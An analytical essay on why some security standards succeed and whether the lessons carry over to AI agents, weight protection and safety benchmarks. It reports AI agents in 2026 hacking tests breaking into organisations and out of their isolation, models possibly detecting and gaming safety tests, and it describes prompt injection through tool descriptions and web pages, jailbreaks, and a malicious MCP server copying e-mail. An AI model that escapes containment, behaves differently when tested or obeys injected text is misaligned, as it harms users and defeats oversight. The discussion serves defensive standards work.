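In August 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its first three standards for algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. It has proposed ending the use of vulnerable algorithms after 2035. On the web, browsers and servers now often combine an old and a new algorithm to agree on a key, so an attacker has to break both. Chrome made this the default in 2024. The new algorithm adds 1,184 bytes to the browser's opening message, where the old one needed only 32, so the message often no longer fits in one packet. Some servers had assumed that it would, and connections to them failed until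 they were repaired. By late 2025, though, more than half of the human traffic to Cloudflare, which serves a large share of websites, used the new method.

The TPM will take longer. The Trusted Computing Group has been working on adding the algorithms to TPM 2.0, but many chips already in computers lack the memory or circuits to run them. A signature from one of the new algorithms takes at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common older one. Challener calls the chip's permanent memory "oceanfront property" because there is so little of it. The key that proves a chip is genuine, which the manufacturer installed in the factory, also uses an older algorithm. Because TPM 2.0 allows algorithms to be exchanged, the group doesn't have to write a new specification, but many owners will still need new hardware.

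### Moving passkeys between companies

FIDO had a different kind of fault to repair. Its sign-in protocol worked, but the alliance had not specified how to move a passkey from one company's password manager to another's. Someone with 80 passkeys who wanted to leave Apple had to sign in to 80 websites and register a new passkey on each, which would take 2 hours and 40 minutes at two minutes per website. In the dispute over trusted computing, Anderson had warned that security technology could make it harder to leave a supplier. Passkeys had this effect even though nobody needed it.

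In October 2024 the alliance published drafts of two specifications. The Credential Exchange Format defines a format for passkeys and passwords that other companies' software can read, and the Credential Exchange Protocol defines how to send them. The new password manager creates a key pair and gives the public key to the old manager, which uses it to encrypt the credentials so that nobody in between can read them. Websites don't have to do anything, because they already have the public keys that match the passkeys.

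The alliance approved the format as a proposed standard in August 2025. Apple and several password managers began using it the next month to transfer passkeys between apps on one device, with the operating system carrying the data. The protocol needed for transfers between devices was still a working draft at the start of 2026, so the repair was incomplete.

It also creates a new risk. A criminal who persuades someone to approve a transfer may get all her synchronised passkeys at once, whereas a fake website can't get any. Password managers ask for a fingerprint or PIN first, but that doesn't protect someone who has been tricked into giving it. The risk is probably worth taking, since people who can't leave a provider have little protection if it raises its prices or secures their accounts badly.

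### The Model Context Protocol changes how clients register

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI agents to tools, needed its first serious security repair within about a year of its release. Its March 2025 specification added optional authorisation using OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program access to her account on another service without revealing her password. For example, to let an AI assistant read her work calendar, she signs in to the calendar service, which sends a short-lived code to the assistant's address. The assistant then exchanges the code for access. If an attacker can make the service send the code to his address, he may get the access instead.

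The service therefore needs to know which programs may request codes and where to send them. MCP at first relied on Dynamic Client Registration, in which a program sends its name and address when it first connects. This is convenient when thousands of assistants and servers have never been in contact, but it lets anyone register under any name. Each server's developer must check that the address is safe, and Bucknall and colleagues report that many developers lacked the expertise to do so.

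In November 2025 the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification began recommending Client ID Metadata Documents instead. The assistant's developer publishes a file on its own website that lists the program's name and permitted addresses, and the service reads it there. An attacker can publish a file on his own domain but not on a well-known developer's. As with FIDO, the check depends on a domain name that a machine can compare.

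Bucknall and colleagues cite a study of servers that implement authorisation, in which 96.6 per cent of those tested had a flaw in how they handled the old method. Some of these flaws let an attacker intercept codes. The percentage matches 115 of the 119 servers tested in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026), which found at least one authentication flaw in every server. The tests included trying to register an address controlled by an attacker and to use the same code twice. The researchers could test only a small part of the roughly 7,973 live servers they had identified, so the percentage may not hold for the rest. About 3,200 other live servers (40.55 per cent of the total) let anyone reach their tools without authentication, though some of these may offer only public information.

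The study is evidence that a new specification does little for servers already in use. It appeared in May 2026, six months after the change, so it can't have prompted the change. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification still allows the old method because some sign-in services do not support the new one. Removing the old method at once would have cut assistants off from those services. But as long as a service accepts the old method, an attacker can choose it, even if every honest program has moved to the new one.

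### Setting a date for removal

MCP's maintainers had no consistent way to retire a feature. They added one in March 2025 and removed it three months later without warning. They described another as deprecated but gave no date for its removal. *Specification Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy* (Delimarsky, 2026) reports that large companies using MCP called indefinite support for old versions "corrosive tech debt". The policy requires at least twelve months between deprecation and removal, and cites the retirement of TLS 1.0 and 1.1 as a precedent. The maintainers can shorten this period to 90 days if a feature has a flaw that can't be fixed in place and that is either being exploited or described in a published security advisory.

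They adopted the policy with the July 2026 specification, which formally deprecated the old registration method. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features*, the official register, lists the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027 as the earliest that could remove it. Removal then would come 20 months after the replacement appeared, compared with 13 years for TLS 1.0 and 1.1. The maintainers still have to decide whether to remove it, and they have not yet removed anything under the policy.

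They do have an advantage that the IETF lacked. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project reports close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software development kits, the ready-made code from which developers build clients and servers. Downloads greatly overstate the number of users, but a change to these kits can reach many products at once. The policy requires the kits to mark deprecated features, and Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features*, the guide to the Python kit, confirms that each one now produces a warning. Delimarsky points out that a developer who rarely updates could skip every version that contains the warning, and that the project has no shared data on which features people still use. The project could therefore reach July 2027 without knowing how many products the removal would break.

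### Who should guard against unsafe commands

In April 2026 MCP's maintainers faced a dispute over whether MCP needed repair. Many MCP servers run on the user's own computer. The AI application starts such a server by giving the operating system a command from a settings file, and the official kits do not check whether the command is safe. The company OX Security warned that an attacker who could influence the settings could run any program on the computer. According to Tom's Hardware, its researchers argued that every developer who builds on MCP inherits this exposure by default. One fix they proposed would have let applications start only verified servers.

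Anthropic replied that the protocol was working as intended. It assumes the settings are trustworthy, so the developer of each application has to keep attackers from changing them. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a critical commentary, quotes the company as calling the design "a secure default". The makers of two popular tools for building with MCP gave similar answers. The Model Context Protocol project's security policy adds that starting a malicious server already allows it to run code on the computer. Anyone who wants to confine a server must do so outside the protocol.

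This argument is sound but incomplete. A program whose purpose is to start other programs can't tell from a command alone whether its owner wanted that command run. The proposed fix would also have stopped every existing local server from starting until its developer published the right description and applications were updated to check it. Verification wouldn't catch every malicious server, either. Bucknall and colleagues describe an unofficial server for the e-mail service Postmark that behaved properly for 15 versions before its developer added code that secretly copied users' messages to an outside address. Checking the developer's identity would probably not have prevented this.

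But OX Security makes a good case for putting the safeguard in the kits, because most developers would then get it without knowing about the danger. If each application needs its own, some developers will leave it out, just as many made mistakes with client registration. Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026) reports that the specification already asks applications to get the user's explicit consent before installing or running a local server. As a compromise, the kits could also warn about unverified servers for a year or two before refusing to start them, much as Chrome warned about unencrypted pages. This would be easier to introduce now than after the number of servers has grown tenfold.

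Changing the protocol cannot prevent some attacks on agents. For example, a malicious tool's description can contain instructions that the AI model may follow. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with phishing, but note that people's susceptibility to scams changes little, whereas developers replace the models behind agents every few months. Before a twelve-month notice period ends, a new model may resist an old attack but be vulnerable to a new one. The sixth condition for success is therefore that a standard's maintainers can update it faster than the threats change, and that someone is responsible for retiring old versions.

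## Do the conditions hold for AI security standards?

AI security covers unauthorised actions by agents as well as attacks on AI systems. Much of it is ordinary computer security, which existing standards such as TLS already cover. Two problems are newer. The first is that AI agents now act for people on other companies' systems. Solving it requires many companies to exchange proofs in a common format, as they do with FIDO. The second is that the weights of a leading model (the numbers that training produces) are worth stealing, so a handful of developers each have to guard their own.

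### Agents that sign in as their owners

A business has two poor choices when a customer's agent arrives at its website, according to Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026). It can block the agent. Amazon blocked Meta's agent, Muse, in September 2026, and in October JPMorgan Chase stopped Muse and other outside agents from opening customers' accounts directly. Or the business can let the agent sign in with the customer's password and one-time code. The site then records an ordinary visit by the customer, so if the agent orders the wrong thing, the records don't show that an agent was involved. The agent can also do anything the customer could do herself.

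The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced on 28 April that two of its working groups would write standards for delegating such tasks safely. The new Agentic Authentication Technical Working Group deals with how people authorise agents and how websites can tell an agent's actions from those of its owner. Its chairs come from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, and its vice-chairs from Amazon, Google and Okta. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the Payments Technical Working Group, which deals with purchases.

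Google gave the payments group its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a format for recording what an agent may buy and how it may pay. Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent, developed with Google, which turns the customer's authorisation into evidence that a shop or bank can check without relying on the agent developer's records. Nawrocki (2026) points out in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that the donation also helps Google keep a central place in the new market.

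### A delegated purchase, step by step

AP2 relies on two signed records called mandates. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, explains that the checkout mandate covers what the customer wants to buy and the payment mandate covers how she will pay. A mandate is "open" while it only sets limits and "closed" once it refers to one order.

Google gives the example of buying tickets the moment they go on sale. Suppose a customer wants two concert tickets, and the sale opens while she is asleep.

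1. She tells her agent to buy two tickets for 12 June from a named seller, for no more than $300 in total, with a particular card.
2. The agent's software writes these limits into two open mandates. She reads them and approves with a fingerprint, and her device signs them.
3. When the sale opens, the agent chooses two seats and the seller sends it a final order for $284.
4. The agent closes the mandates by signing an authorisation for that order and that amount.
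5. The seller compares the order with the checkout mandate, and the card issuer compares the amount, card and time with the payment mandate. Each receives only the details it needs.
6. The issuer pays. The customer's identity, her instructions and the purchase are now in one signed record, which either side can produce in a dispute.

If the agent tries to spend $340 or buy from another seller, the purchase fails at the fifth step. A computer can compare 340 with 300 as reliably as it can compare two web addresses. If the customer is awake, she can also approve the final order.

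### What a valid mandate leaves open

The seller and the issuer can check that a purchase is within the limits, but not that the customer wanted it. For example, the two seats might be behind a pillar. She would never have chosen them, but her mandate did not mention the view. She could add a condition about the view, but she could not list everything she might care about, and if she had to, she would have little need for an agent. The agent may also have misunderstood her at the second step and written 12 July in the mandate, and she may have approved it without noticing the mistake.

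An agent can also do a lot of damage through purchases that are each within the limits. If a mandate allows $50 per purchase and sets no total, 40 purchases will cost the customer $2,000. Even if the customer sets a total, a shop can't enforce it, because it doesn't know what the agent has bought elsewhere. The card issuer or the customer's digital wallet has to track the agent's total spending.

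One response is to ask a human to approve anything important. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that Dominic Forrest of iProov recommended this at FIDO's 2026 conference. iProov sells face-recognition checks, but the distinction he drew is valid. He argued that a passkey or password alone cannot show whether a person or her agent approved an action, but that an agent has no live face to present.

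Forrest also mentioned people who have more than a hundred agents. If each of 100 agents asked for approval five times a day, and each request took 20 seconds, their owner would spend about 2 hours and 47 minutes a day on approvals and would soon stop reading the requests. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads digital identity work at the US standards institute NIST, warned the same conference about this "consent exhaustion". Agents therefore have to ask for approval rarely, and the limits in the mandate have to govern most of what they do.

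### Drafts, rivals and two public bodies

Google released version 0.2 of AP2, which supports purchases in the customer's absence, when it announced the donation. FIDO has been slower to publish specifications of its own. In May, FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* described work under way but listed no specifications. In September the alliance's chief executive, Shikiar, still described the main tasks as "the work ahead" in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026). FIDO appears not to have published a finished specification for agents by mid-November. Its first specifications took much longer than this, but its competitors have not waited for it.

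In October, Meta and the AI company Sierra published draft 0.1 of their Personal Agent Protocol. It lets a business tell agents which addresses to use, verify which agent is calling and tie the session to that agent's key. By early November the identity company Descope had announced software that supports the draft. Another company, Proof, introduced a protocol called x401 in June. Proof now claims to be the first with such a system in production, according to Biometric Update's *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity* (2026). A shop that had to support three or four formats would lose much of the benefit of a standard.

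The IETF is working on a more general layer. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to identify and authorise agents with standards that companies already use, including OAuth, without proposing a new protocol. Employees of Amazon's cloud division, OpenAI and Okta, among others, wrote the draft, and the IETF working group on identifying software has adopted it.

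A broader IETF proposal has met more resistance. In July 2026 the IETF held a session on whether to form a working group for communication between agents. According to the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF*, the chairs stressed that they could coordinate with the Linux Foundation's work on MCP but not direct it. Hayes (2026), in *IETF Bets on Agent Interoperability*, reports polls of 154 to 51 in favour of a group and 124 to 38 against its proposed scope. The article comes from a little-known news site and contradicts itself, calling the group chartered but also saying that the charter needs rewriting and approval. If the counts are right, most participants wanted the IETF to act but had not agreed on what it should do.

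NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative early in 2026. Bucknall and colleagues note that its stated aims include American technological dominance as well as trusted agents. Under the initiative, NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) published a concept paper asking how organisations identify agents, limit their permissions and record what they do. The paper received around 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages of attachments. Galluzzo said the respondents disagreed about whether to adapt existing standards or write new ones, though more favoured adapting them. In mid-November, NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* summarised the comments, but the centre was still deciding on the project's scope and whether to build a demonstration.

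### Who would adopt proof of delegation first

Shops gain little from checking mandates until customers' agents carry them, and developers gain little from having their agents carry mandates until shops check them. An employer doesn't have this problem, because it controls both the agents and the systems they use. Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows* describes a product in which a company's agents start with no permissions and never hold its passwords, and a supervisor approves sensitive actions with a passkey. Google had similar control over both sides when it gave its own employees security keys.

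Visa and Mastercard could give shops an incentive to check mandates, since they set the rules on who pays for fraud. In October 2015 they made American shops without chip readers liable for some fraud with counterfeit cards, which gave those shops a reason to buy readers. They could similarly protect a shop from disputed charges if it had checked a valid mandate. Google and OpenAI could build mandates into their agents by default. FIDO could test products cheaply by sending them expired, over-limit or altered mandates, much as it now tests sign-in.

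However, proof that an agent is genuine does not oblige anyone to accept it. Amazon has a vice-chair in FIDO's working group and still blocks Muse. Shops earn money from advertisements and recommendations that an agent may ignore, so some may turn away agents even when their credentials are valid.

### Why protecting weights is a different kind of problem

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's restrictions and train away its safeguards. The developer can't recall a copied model the way a bank can cancel a stolen password. The thief might exploit a flaw in a server, bribe an employee or tamper with a supplier's equipment. The developer has to defend against all of these, and no single check can do that the way one check defeats a look-alike website.

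AI developers don't need to protect model weights in the same way, because their security systems don't have to work together. A standard for protecting weights therefore lacks the network effect that makes FIDO's standard valuable. However, a developer can replace a weak defence immediately without breaking compatibility with anyone else's systems.

The main reason for a common standard is that much of the harm from a theft would fall on people other than the developer. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion, and a $100 million security programme would reduce the chance of theft by two percentage points. The developer would save an expected $20 million, so it would lose money on the programme, even though society as a whole would save an expected $200 million, twice the programme's cost.

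Securing an AI developer also requires more secrecy than designing a protocol. The IETF invited researchers to attack drafts of TLS 1.3 in public, because a good protocol remains secure when everyone knows how it works. Publishing a description of a developer's network, alarms and staff checks, however, would help a spy. Companies can publish general requirements, but someone has to visit a developer to check whether it meets them.

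### What other industries do

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) looked at how the United States enforces security in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals, electricity, health care and payment cards. They conclude that a regime needs an institution with authority and expertise, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance and a means of enforcement. Where one of these is weak, fewer companies comply and more security gaps remain.

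These regimes have little in common with FIDO, which makes products work together. They are meant to make organisations spend more on security than they would choose to. The closest to a consortium standard is the payment card standard, which the card industry wrote itself. Shops follow it because they could otherwise be fined or lose the ability to take cards. No private body has comparable power over AI developers, except perhaps the largest cloud companies, and several of those develop leading models themselves.

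Mitch and colleagues compare four options for AI:

| Option | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government sets and enforces standards | High | High | High |
| Government buys only from approved developers | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certifies its own members | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation with government | Low | Low | Low |

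The first would include in-person inspections, attacks by government testers, whistleblower protections and penalties up to the suspension of operations. Under the third, an outside auditor would examine each developer, and a committee would keep a public register of those that passed.

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, since nobody has yet tried the options on AI developers. Mitch and colleagues also warn that strict rules could keep small companies out of the market and help foreign competitors. A government regime can also lapse, as when Congress let the legal authority for the chemical programme, one of their cases, expire in July 2023.

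Even so, their comparison supports inspection for the developers whose models would be most dangerous in the wrong hands. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, point out that these developers face state-backed attackers, whom no company can handle alone. Government testers may know how such attackers operate and can keep their findings secret. Inspection is also affordable because there are so few of these developers. If 20 experts spent a month a year at each of ten developers, the work would equal about 17 full-time jobs. Attackers would also want the inspectors' files, so an inspectorate would need very good security of its own.

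The government could build on existing work. An earlier RAND report defined five levels of security for model weights, and the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to maintain adequate cybersecurity. But Mitch and colleagues found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft drew on a variety of standards in their published plans. An inspector would need to turn these into one set of requirements and decide what counts as meeting them.

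### The parts of weight security that a standard could cover

Some defences are narrow enough to test by machine. A model's weights are much larger than its answers, so a developer can limit how much data each server may send out. Suppose the weights take up 1,000 gigabytes and each server may send one gigabyte a day. An attacker would need 1,000 days to copy the weights through one server, but only ten days through 100 servers. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun to use such limits. An inspector could test a limit by trying to exceed it, and a developer could repeat the test after every change.

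Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 experts and leaders in industry, government and civil society what mattered most for AI security. Two of the ten highest-rated priorities were processors that protect a model while it is running and a tamper-resistant module built to hold its weights. Chip companies could write specifications for these, as they did for the TPM. Methods for auditing AI companies also made the list. Gekker and colleagues disclose a conflict of interest here, since some of them work for Irregular, which sells such audits.

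The verdicts on the two cases are as follows.

| Condition for success | Proof that an agent acts within limits | Protection of model weights |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow problem that a machine can check, with a benefit for the first adopter | **Mostly.** A machine can check limits but not what the owner meant, and employers can benefit first | **Mostly no.** A developer benefits alone, but thieves have too many routes for one check |
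| An accepted process, usable patents and little legal risk | **Partly.** Major companies take part in FIDO's work, but some also promote rival protocols | **Partly.** A few developers could agree on requirements, but much of the detail must stay secret |
| A test of the right property, cheap enough to repeat | **Partly.** FIDO could test how products handle mandates, but not an agent's judgement | **No.** A realistic test needs skilled attackers, although single defences are easier to test |
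| A reason to accept checks, and someone to maintain the reference values | **Probably.** Agents need access to shops and banks, and their developers can publish the keys | **Not yet.** Developers need pressure from a law or a large buyer, and inspectors need agreed requirements |
| A few actors who can make it the default, or a body that can require its use | **Yes.** Agent developers and card networks can do this | **Yes.** A government could inspect the few developers concerned |
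| Updates faster than the threats, and someone to retire old versions | **Unproven.** No final standard exists, and attacks on agents change quickly | **Partly.** Developers have no old versions to support, but written requirements may fall behind |

### Hostile text has no exact remedy

Instructions in a web page or a malicious tool's description can mislead an agent even when it has a valid mandate. Such attacks are called prompt injection. Databases once had a similar weakness, because attackers could type commands into website forms. Programmers largely solved it by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model, however, receives its owner's instructions and the page it is reading as one stream of text. Developers have trained models to tell the two apart, but no known method does so reliably.

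In its concept paper, NIST (2026) asked for controls that prevent or reduce such attacks. Nobody has a complete remedy yet, so a standards body can't specify one. It could publish a test made up of known attacks, but developers would train their models to pass it, and a good score would then be weak evidence that a model can resist new attacks.

A standard can still limit the damage. If a hostile page tricks the ticket-buying agent into ordering gift cards, the purchase will fail because the mandate doesn't allow it. If the page tricks the agent into buying bad seats, the purchase will succeed, but the customer can't lose more than $300. Exact limits are more useful because agents are easy to fool. Payment limits don't help when a hostile message tricks an agent into sending private e-mail to a stranger. Preventing that requires limits on what the agent may read and where it may send things.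 Participants in Gekker and colleagues' study ranked such permissions third in importance.

### Will the break-ins of 2026 create demand?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, although the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In September, *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) described how problems with agents were pushing FIDO, iProov and others towards human approval.

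Bucknall and colleagues describe the worm that the student Robert Morris released in November 1988 as a turning point for internet security, because it disabled more than 6,000 computers on a network whose users had largely trusted each other. The US Defense Department's research agency set up an emergency response centre within weeks. But Netscape didn't publish its encryption for the web until more than six years after the worm, when companies wanted to sell things online, and websites were slow to adopt it. The worm convinced people that they had a security problem, but it didn't give individual websites a reason to pay for encryption.

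The break-ins of 2026 may have a similar effect, but they are a poor argument for mandates in particular. The agents forced their way in, so requiring them to prove whom they act for would not have stopped them, though better isolation might have. A developer could run a program inside its test environment that tries every known way to reach the outside, and treat any success as a failure of the environment. This test is exact and easy to repeat, and it protects the developer even if no other company uses it. It also helps protect weights, because a thief has to get them out through the same connections. But an agent that is good at finding new flaws may find a way out that the program does not try, so developers would have to keep adding to the program as their models improved.

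## Do the conditions hold for AI safety standards?

AI safety is about serious harm from a model's own behaviour or from people who misuse it. If a model tells an untrained person how to make a nerve agent, the danger lies in the answer itself, even though nobody has broken into a server or stolen a password. A safety standard therefore has to specify which answers are dangerous and how many are too many.

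Two consortia have worked on different parts of AI safety standards. MLCommons has built a safety benchmark, a common test for comparing AI systems. The Frontier Model Forum has looked for shared practice on dangerous-capability thresholds, the points at which a developer decides that a model needs extra safeguards or should not be released.

### How MLCommons grades a chatbot

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the first full version of the MLCommons benchmark. It covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, indiscriminate weapons, self-harm, defamation and specialised advice, such as on health or law. MLCommons sends a chatbot prompts on these subjects and keeps some hidden so that developers can't train on them. A group of AI models judges whether each answer is acceptable, and people check a small share of the judgements. The chatbot gets one of five grades,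 from Poor to Excellent, for each hazard and overall.

Like FIDO's conformance tests, this test is automated, so a developer can repeat it for each new version. Anyone could join the working group, which chose the hazards by consensus. To prevent the kind of outdated certificate that discredited the Common Criteria, MLCommons requires a company that advertises a grade to offer the system exactly as tested. If the company changes even the system prompt (the standing instructions it gives the chatbot), it must present the new version as untested. It also may not train a chatbot to refuse every question on the tested topics. MLCommons can permanently ban a system whose developer breaks these rules.

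The judging is much less exact than FIDO's comparison of two web addresses. The AI judges make mistakes, and they are much more likely to call a safe answer unsafe than the reverse. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the margin of error can span several grades, so a buyer can't always be sure that a chatbot graded Good is safer than one graded Fair. The benchmark also tests only one question and answer at a time, so it wouldn't show whether someone could extract dangerous instructions through ten harmless-looking questions.

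### Why a clean test proves so little

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 prompts at random from everything people might ask, and the model answers all of them safely. If p is the share of all prompts that would produce a dangerous answer, the chance of seeing none in the test is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

This equals 5 per cent when p is about 0.3 per cent. The tester can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate is no higher than 0.3 per cent. If people use the model 10 million times, it could still give up to 30,000 dangerous answers. To lower the limit to one failure in 10 million uses, the tester would need about 30 million prompts without a failure.

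Society can tolerate 30,000 defamatory answers more easily than one working recipe for a pandemic virus. FIDO's tests avoid most of this difficulty because a server applies the same written rule to every signature, and an engineer who doubts the result can read the code. Nobody can yet read a model's weights well enough to predict its answers.

The calculation also assumes that users choose their prompts at random, whereas an attacker looks for prompts that make the model fail. Ghosh and colleagues describe an experiment by the company PRISM Eval, whose software kept revising its attacks on a model. In fewer than five rounds, the effectiveness of a prompt could rise from 8 to 78 per cent. Attacks that worked on one model often worked less well on another, so a fixed list of prompts will miss many attacks.

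MLCommons has begun to test for this with a separate benchmark of jailbreaks, which are messages designed to get around a model's safeguards. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* calls the difference between a system's ordinary score and its score under attack the "Resilience Gap". In MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, 35 of the 39 systems got a lower grade under attack, 29 of them by one grade and six by two. None did better than Good under attack, and none earned Excellent even without an attack.

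MLCommons did not name the systems, and it warns that the judges' error rates are still too high for high-stakes decisions. It planned to release the full version in the first quarter of 2026 but still listed the benchmark as a draft in June.

A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. For years, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars cut emissions when it detected a laboratory test. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a model could acquire similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during tests that it suspected it was being tested.

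If a model can detect tests, a clean result could be almost worthless. Suppose a model gives dangerous answers to 5 per cent of ordinary prompts, but detects 99 per cent of test prompts and answers those safely. Of 1,000 test prompts, only about ten would show how it normally behaves. The chance that it answers all ten safely is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. So the tester would probably find no dangerous answers, even though the model would give about 500,000 in 10 million ordinary uses.

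Developers also change their models quickly. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) draws lessons for AI from workshops that the think tanks CSET and CNAS held in 2022 on standards in five other fields, including medical devices. American regulators let some devices reach the market more quickly if they are very similar to an approved one. A manufacturer can then make a series of small changes, each harmless on its own, and end up with a device quite unlike the one that regulators examined. Workshop participants called this "predicate creep".

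Narayanan and colleagues think the method would work even less well for AI, because engineers don't understand well how a change in training data or size will affect a model. A developer should therefore repeat the whole test after a series of small changes, even if none of them seemed to matter. This is easy with an automated benchmark but much harder with a study in which experts spend weeks testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

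### Where developers draw the line

These expert studies matter most for thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) surveyed the safety policies of the Forum's members, which at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Most such policies use two thresholds in sequence. A model crosses the first when it has a capability, such as helping a beginner make a known chemical weapon, that could enable extreme harm without further safeguards. The developer then adds safeguards and applies the second threshold, which is whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer should restrict the model or pause its development.

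The members largely agree on which dangers belong in these policies. Each member's policy covers at least two of three areas: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyber attacks and dangerous behaviour by the AI system itself. The members have not agreed on how much risk is acceptable, and they have little history from which to calculate risk. AI developers rely mainly on expert opinion, whereas nuclear engineers can often estimate a risk from a component's past failures. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) also describes biological thresholds as hard to set and evaluate.

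Even with a good estimate of a model's risk, developers would have to decide what to compare it with. A developer can use a fixed level of risk, but may then have to hold back a model while less careful competitors release theirs. Or it can consider only the risk its model adds to what is already available, which allows the total to rise gradually. Suppose existing models add one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and a developer may release a new model if it adds no more than 0.1 points. Ten releases that each add 0.1 points would double the total to two points, even if every developer followed the rule. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep" and regards the choice of baseline as an open question.

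Competition has already affected at least one AI company's safety policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

A standard could avoid the argument over a single threshold by setting a range. An international standard did this for the largest banks, letting them choose how much debt to hold within certain limits. A presenter at the CSET workshops noted that banks typically chose the riskiest level allowed because it was the most profitable. AI developers under commercial pressure would probably do the same, so the people writing the standard should assume that the loosest permitted threshold will become the normal one.

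### Why going first brings less benefit

A bank that adopts passkeys protects its own customers even if other banks don't adopt them, and it may save money on text messages. Preventing AI misuse, by contrast, mostly protects people who aren't the developer's customers, and one developer acting alone may not protect them very well.

Suppose five developers offer equally capable models, and four of them reliably refuse to help make a nerve agent. Someone determined to make one will use the fifth. The other four have paid for safeguards and frustrated legitimate chemists with needless refusals, but have prevented little harm. In the adoption model, a standard requiring these refusals offers developers almost no private gain, and much of its public benefit comes only when every developer has adopted it.

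Developers have more reason to prevent harm from a model's own behaviour. If an agent deletes a customer's files, the customer may leave, and the developer can reduce that risk on its own. Some would-be attackers will also give up after the first refusal. But a developer could not pay for all the damage from a catastrophe, so even here it has less reason to take care than the public would want.

Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules* (2026) reports a discussion in which developers and standards bodies were more hopeful. Joslyn Barnhart of Google DeepMind argued that a safety incident would be the worst thing for AI adoption, so the whole industry had an interest in raising the minimum level of safety. Lee Wan Sie, a Singapore government official, pointed out that OpenAI had obtained certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI, although nobody required it. She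 thought companies would use such certificates to stand out from competitors.

Narayanan and colleagues describe how property developers voluntarily adopted the LEED standard for green buildings to advertise their buildings and save on running costs. A good safety grade might similarly help sell a chatbot to a bank or a school. But these buyers mainly want to avoid trouble for themselves, and have much less reason to pay for protection against a weapon that a stranger might build with the same model.

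The small number of frontier developers helps, because their experts can meet in one room, and the Frontier Model Forum's members already share some information about threats. But with so few participants, one breaking an agreement does more damage. A website that refuses to adopt HTTPS exposes its own visitors, but one lax developer can offer a dangerous capability to the whole world. The Forum can recommend a practice to its members, but it can't bind developers that never joined, and DeepSeek and xAI were not members when it surveyed the policies. A common threshold also can't do much about a model that anyone can download and strip of its safeguards.

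### Is it too early to standardise the frontier?

In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (2025), Roberts and Ziosi argue that formal bodies such as ISO should not try to standardise frontier AI. The two Oxford researchers interviewed 50 people who write or use AI standards. An ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months to develop, and several generations of models may appear in that time. Some interviewees also doubted that a certificate would keep its value for long after a laboratory issued it.

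Roberts and Ziosi also explain why the IETF is an imperfect guide. Companies needed its protocols to connect their products, so they had a strong reason to help write and use them. AI developers can sell their models without a common safety standard, and several, including OpenAI, were largely absent from the formal standards bodies, according to the interviews. Roberts and Ziosi therefore reject the idea that nimble new consortia should simply replace ISO, as the IETF once did for the internet. Governments trust ISO and its sister bodies and can refer to their standards in law, which could put pressure on developers that the market doesn't.

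They propose that formal bodies handle what they call "trailing-edge" matters, such as how a company should organise its risk management, while MLCommons, other consortia and government AI institutes work out the detailed, fast-changing tests. This division of labour has already begun. MLCommons reports that two ISO standards on testing AI cite its benchmarks as examples, and it is helping to write a third on what makes a good benchmark.

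O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung had earlier argued for urgency in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Lawmakers often refer to an existing standard instead of writing technical rules themselves. If safety researchers have not clearly written down their best methods by the time a law is drafted, the law may refer to a weaker standard. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest setting up a new body if the existing ones prove unsuitable, but warn that this would take several years, so nobody should expect to add standards quickly once researchers have solved the technical problems.

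Later events support this. At the February 2026 discussion, Barnhart said that regulators had already referred to standards that did not yet exist, and that helping write them had become a top priority for Google DeepMind. Other fields have been slow even when the need was obvious. Workshop participants heard that a new American workplace safety rule can take 10 to 12 years.

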